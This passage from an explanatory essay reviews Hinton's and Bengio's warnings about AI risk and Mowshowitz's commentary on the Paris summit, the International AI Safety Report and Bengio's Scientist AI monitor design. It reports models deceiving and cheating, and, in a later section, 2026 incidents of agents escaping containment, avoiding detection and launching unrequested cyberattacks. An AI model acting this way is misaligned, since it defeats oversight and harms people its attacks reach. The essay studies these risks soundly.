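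People had also asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it left no room for other subjects. He replied in his 2024 essay that nobody asks campaigners to stop discussing climate change for fear of harming the discussion of child labour. The comparison is fair up to a point, but legislators have limited time and may well spend it on whichever danger sounds worst. The objection is about priorities, so it could be entirely correct without making extinction any less likely.

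Mitchell's history complicates the argument from sacrifice. If losing a job at Google makes a warning more credible, her warning about a different problem deserves at least as much credit as Hinton's.

### Experts as forecasters

Hinton's best-known forecast before 2023 came in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. When he left Google, readers of *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* argued about whether he had been right. One thought he had been mostly right about the technology, which already beat the average radiologist on many tasks, but completely wrong about the consequences, since hospitals still needed to train radiologists. Another pointed out that radiologists also perform image-guided procedures, which are much harder to automate. Hinton had judged fairly well what a network could learn,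 but he had misjudged what the job involved and how hospitals would respond.

Forecasting whether people will lose control of AI means predicting what the systems will be able to do, and what companies, governments and the systems themselves will then do. Hinton's knowledge helps with the first prediction, but much less with the second.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, assesses how much weight the three Turing winners' views deserve. Hinton had persuaded a friend of the author that May, and the author thought the friend had moved too far. The essay credits the three with backing neural networks when most of the field did not, and with persisting through years of little progress. But they may have been right partly for the wrong reason, because they expected networks to work by resembling the brain. They had also fallen behind the people building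 the newest models and, like almost everyone else, had failed to predict the progress of the previous few years. The author concluded that they deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any single expert deserves less on this question than a physicist would on the power of a bomb, because nobody has a record of forecasting superintelligence.

Bengio conceded part of this in his 2024 essay. He wrote that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, including himself, had thought such abilities were decades away, and that the three most cited experts in the field were now worried. The earlier mistake makes that worry weaker evidence, since researchers who badly underestimated the pace of progress could now be overestimating it. But Bengio concluded only that governments should plan for both rapid progress and a long delay.

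In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton on Ezra Klein's podcast that "All of his predictions have been wrong." He called Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity "not grounded on science". *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reported Hinton's answer the following month. Hinton said he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He added that rogue agents communicating with one another had sounded like fantasy only a few years earlier, and that this had now "all happened".

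Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, was plainly wrong to say "all". Hinton was right about neural networks when few people agreed with him, and not all his mistakes were on the side of alarm. He expected AI to progress too quickly in radiology but, as he admitted when he left Google, far too slowly in general. In June, Fortune (2026) reported his newer forecast that AI will outstrip the world's best mathematicians within a decade, which also looks more likely to be too slow than too fast. Huang had a better point about the 10% to 20%, which is a personal judgement, not a calculation. The bus comparison shows why even a rough figure of that size would matter, but not that the figure is right. It also assumes that people would give up little by staying off the bus, which Huang would surely dispute.

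### Why should anyone who is already worried care?

In October 2024, just after Hinton won the Nobel Prize, a LessWrong user posted *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, asking why so many other members cared about his opinion. Neither Hinton nor LeCun had changed the user's own view much, and the user guessed that people cited Hinton mainly because he impressed the public and the elite.

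Many of the replies agreed. One suggested that Hinton might have evidence others lacked because he had seen unreleased models at Google, but Hinton had named no such evidence and had left the company more than a year earlier. Another said that anyone who already understood the problem in detail shouldn't change their view much, while outsiders could take Hinton's worry as a clear sign that the concern was credible. A third said that Hinton's concern is stronger evidence that worrying about AI "isn't silly" than that it "is correct". He has deep technical knowledge and no obvious stake in frightening people, so it is hard to dismiss the worry as a fantasy of people who think AI is magic.

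As in the worked example, a reader who has never examined the arguments may reasonably raise their estimate from 5% to 17% on hearing about Hinton, but someone who has spent years studying them should hardly change theirs. Mowshowitz was in the second group and was already alarmed when Hinton left Google.

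## What did he make of Hinton's Nobel remarks, Bengio's report and their proposals?

On 8 October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. The next day Hassabis won a share of the Chemistry prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. In *AI #85*, Mowshowitz congratulated Hinton and Hassabis and predicted that AI would be central to more and more scientific progress. He thought this "felt early", though less so than readers might expect. Only Hassabis's prize really supports the prediction, because it was for a scientific result that AI had produced. Hinton's was for helping to make such systems possible, and he used the attention to warn about them.

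### Hinton's press conference

On the day of the announcement, Hinton told reporters that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and that this made him wonder whether AI would take control once it was smarter than people, according to MIRI's *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024). His May 2023 talk had a better argument, because it explained why a system with almost any goal would try to gain more control. The Nobel version relies only on examples from people and animals, in which the less intelligent party never had the chance to design the more intelligent one. But it is easy to grasp, and Hinton was now making it to his largest audience ever. It is also close to the "overlords" question that Mowshowitz had recommended in *AI #11* for most people.

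Fortune (2024) reported that Hinton, barely more than a minute into his remarks, said he was "particularly proud" that one of his students had fired Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that he had better leave it there. The student was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had joined Helen Toner and other board members in removing Altman in November 2023. When reporters asked Hinton to explain, he said that Altman had turned out to care much less about safety than about profits. But the board gave a lack of candour as its reason, Altman was back within days, and Sutskever publicly regretted his own part. Altman and Hinton had both signed the Statement on AI Risk six months before the firing, so Hinton clearly did not take Altman's signature as proof of good conduct.

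Hinton hoped the prize would make people take his warnings more seriously. It made him more famous. Two months later, strangers were asking him for selfies and a flight attendant had announced his presence over the intercom, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton*. The prize is hardly evidence about the danger, because the committee was judging work he had done decades earlier. It was valuable because more people would listen to his arguments, including people with the power to act on them.

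In August 2025 Hinton proposed a remedy based on one of those few examples. A mother is more intelligent than her baby, yet the baby controls her to some extent, because evolution gave her instincts that make her respond to it. He called this "the only model we have" and said that a superintelligent AI would replace him if it wasn't going to parent him (Fortune, 2025). He thought most superintelligent AIs with a maternal instinct would choose to keep it, because they wouldn't want people to die.

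The word "most" is worrying because one powerful system without the instinct might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A baby's mother also decides where it lives and what it eats, so even if the idea worked, people would survive but might never be in charge again, which is still an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. Nobody knows how to build such an instinct into a machine. Hinton's proposal would need an alignment technique that works on smarter-than-human systems, and in 2023 Mowshowitz expected that most techniques of the time would not.

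### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the countries attending the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, commissioned a review of the evidence on advanced AI and made Bengio its chair. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, with British government support. The team of 96 included experts nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025).

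The climate panel's member governments approve its summaries line by line. Governments have less power over the AI report. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), had more than 100 contributors. Twenty-nine nations and the same three organisations each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over the content. This makes the conclusions more independent and also easier for a government to ignore, because no minister has agreed to them.

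In the 2025 edition, the experts found that AI systems were increasingly able to plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight, and that they matched people with PhDs on tests in biology, chemistry and physics (Lowey, 2025, *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal*). The experts disagreed most about Hinton's and Bengio's main fear, that AI would escape human control. They broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not do this, but some thought it implausible within several years, others thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. Bengio was firmly among the worried, but readers can't learn from this range of views how worried to be.

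A year later, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some leading models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation, and safeguards weren't keeping up. The experts on the safety report he led also described a rise in AI-powered scams and cyberattacks. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* quotes them as writing that it was "hard to predict" whether capabilities would keep improving as quickly. In February 2026, models could pass medical licensing exams but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

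That caution was reasonable, but an annual report goes out of date quickly. By late November, Mowshowitz (2026) was telling readers in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics for more than a century. A government that took "hard to predict" as a reason to wait for the next edition would have been poorly prepared.

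### The Paris summit

The experts had timed the 2025 edition to inform the summit in Paris that February. Knott notes in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the final statement contains nothing concrete about AI risks and doesn't mention the report. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz quoted the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that the report had "no place" at the event and that people had discussed it in a little hotel room elsewhere. He also quoted the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who asked readers to imagine a climate summit whose hosts invited the fossil fuel industry, ignored the climate panel's reports and never mentioned climate change.

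Mowshowitz blamed the governments for this. He had thought the earlier summits were perhaps the most promising step towards international coordination on AI safety, but he now described the Paris meeting as "centrally coordination against AI Safety". He thought the French hosts mainly wanted investment and had adopted the positions of Mistral, a French AI company with close links to the government. The American delegation had insisted that the statement leave out existential risk. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", and Mowshowitz concluded that Vance intended to follow a path that would get everyone killed. Britain and the United States both refused to sign. Mowshowitz thought that Britain was right to refuse, because the statement was worse than nothing, but that the Americans did so for the wrong reasons.

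If he was right about these motives, a better report would have made little difference, because the French and American governments had reasons not to want the evidence Bengio and his colleagues could supply. Mowshowitz's language was extreme, but his view of the summit was not unusual. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes a turn from caution to boosterism and "deep fractures in international AI governance".

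Bengio was more polite. He welcomed the discussions of health and the environment, then said that world leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed this opportunity. Mowshowitz listed him among "those who need to summarize the outcomes politely". When Amodei also called the summit a missed opportunity, Mowshowitz replied that it was far worse, because governments were tearing down the basis for future cooperation. The same criticism applies to Bengio's wording, but he probably had good reason to be careful, since he was asking those governments to keep supporting his report.

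Mowshowitz was less certain about the future than the angriest parts of his post suggest. Near the beginning he wrote that the dream of the summits seemed dead, but by the end he still thought some future cooperation was possible, because more capable AI would force people to face the situation and there would probably be crises. He expected any action to follow such a crisis, and to be hasty and badly informed because governments had chosen not to prepare.

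### SB 1047 and voluntary promises

Mowshowitz thought the summits' most concrete legacy would probably be the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In the Paris post he listed what such voluntary promises need to work: few enough companies to hold responsible, companies willing to cooperate, outsiders able to see what the companies are doing, and someone ready to intervene in time. He thought the world more or less had the small number of companies but lacked everything else. Meta had made it clear that it wouldn't cooperate, and he had "less than no faith" that the US government would intervene.

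California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to publish safety plans, accept outside audits and report serious incidents. Hinton and Bengio both supported it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Mowshowitz wrote that without the bill and President Biden's executive order, which President Trump had revoked, people lacked even the basic transparency they needed to check on the companies. On this view, the bill was valuable because it would have shown governments when they needed to take further action. He also thought events had shown that people were right to want regulation passed while it was still politically possible.

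### Bengio's Scientist AI

Since 2025 Bengio has put most of his effort into a technical remedy. That June he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is trying to build what he calls a Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but does not pursue goals.

Bengio described the design to Wiblin in April 2026. Companies now train a model first to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people reward. Bengio thinks that imitation teaches models human drives such as self-preservation, and that the rewards teach them to please people or cheat. He would use mostly the same data but label most sentences as "someone said this", and mathematical proofs and scientific measurements as facts. The model would then have to explain why people say what they say. If many people say the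 earth is flat, the best explanation is that they have a false belief. When asked about a claim, the finished model would give the probability that it is true and an estimate of how far to trust that number.

Such a model could first act as a guard on another AI system. Before that system acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the software would block the action if the probability was too high. Critics have objected that customers want agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and a pure predictor isn't one. Bengio now thinks he can turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve the user's goal while remaining safe.

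Bengio became much more optimistic about the plan over the months before the interview, because he had worked out mathematical conditions for training such a system that make the chance of it doing harm of its own accord vanishingly small. Training a leading model from scratch this way would cost billions. LawZero is also adapting existing open models, which is much cheaper but loses the guarantee. Even the full guarantee doesn't cover a person who removes the safeguards or uses the system to seize power. He accepts this, and now thinks a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than accidental loss of control.

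In a 2026 interview, Mowshowitz criticised a hope similar to Bengio's. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* describe his reply to Davidad, an AI safety researcher who had lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 70% to under 5%. Davidad expected market pressure to move developers towards constitutional training, which teaches a model to follow a set of written principles. Mowshowitz puts much of his own hope in such methods, but he replied that any plan fails if it needs everyone to adopt the better technique. He also objected to the arithmetic, because a 95% chance of solving alignment leaves at least a 5% risk of catastrophe, and possibly more since other things can go wrong.

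Mowshowitz's point about adoption raises a serious problem for Scientist AI. Wiblin asked Bengio why companies weren't investing in the idea if it might also produce more capable models. Bengio said that they didn't really understand it, since he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that they were too absorbed in competing to make more than small changes to their current methods. The first obstacle will go away when Bengio publishes, but the second is the kind of ordinary human behaviour Mowshowitz had in mind.

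Mowshowitz and Bengio largely agree that technical work alone won't be enough. Bengio wants international agreements to accompany it, starting with a coalition of democracies that would develop advanced AI safely, share the benefits and promise not to use it to dominate other countries. In February 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that at the current rate humanity would lose even if it "heroically" solved the technical problems. But he thought nationalism had, at least for the time being, ended any hope of effective joint institutions, which would include Bengio's coalition.

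### Proposals after the incidents of 2026

The crises Mowshowitz had expected began within two years. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio described incidents from the months before September 2026 in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Hinton briefed US senators on 16 September. Bengio was optimistic about his own method but evidently not about the companies, because on 8 October he published an open letter urging employees who put safety first to leave them (Bengio 2026).

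Mowshowitz had agreed in 2023 that people should keep asking laboratory staff to stop. But the employees most likely to respond to Bengio's request are the ones who care most about safety, and if they leave, his own Scientist AI will have fewer supporters inside the companies that could afford to train it.

Days later Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 other researchers in calling for an international body to enforce AI safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The signatories wanted companies to deny internet access by default to any model capable of hacking, according to Kervin's *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (2026). They also wanted breaches involving AI made public, according to Nichols's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international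 AI regulator* (2026). A year earlier both men had signed a much broader statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Companies could apply the rules proposed in the new letter to models they already have.

These proposals would supply much of what Mowshowitz found missing after Paris. Public reports of breaches would let outsiders see what was happening, and an international body with real powers could intervene. Keeping models offline is a weaker protection if, as Hinton warned in 2023, a capable system could persuade people to act for it. The international body would need the support of governments like those that disappointed Mowshowitz in Paris.

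Mowshowitz's own mood had improved by then. In his Thanksgiving roundup, he thanked everyone who was "increasingly rallying to fight the good fight" and was grateful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed".
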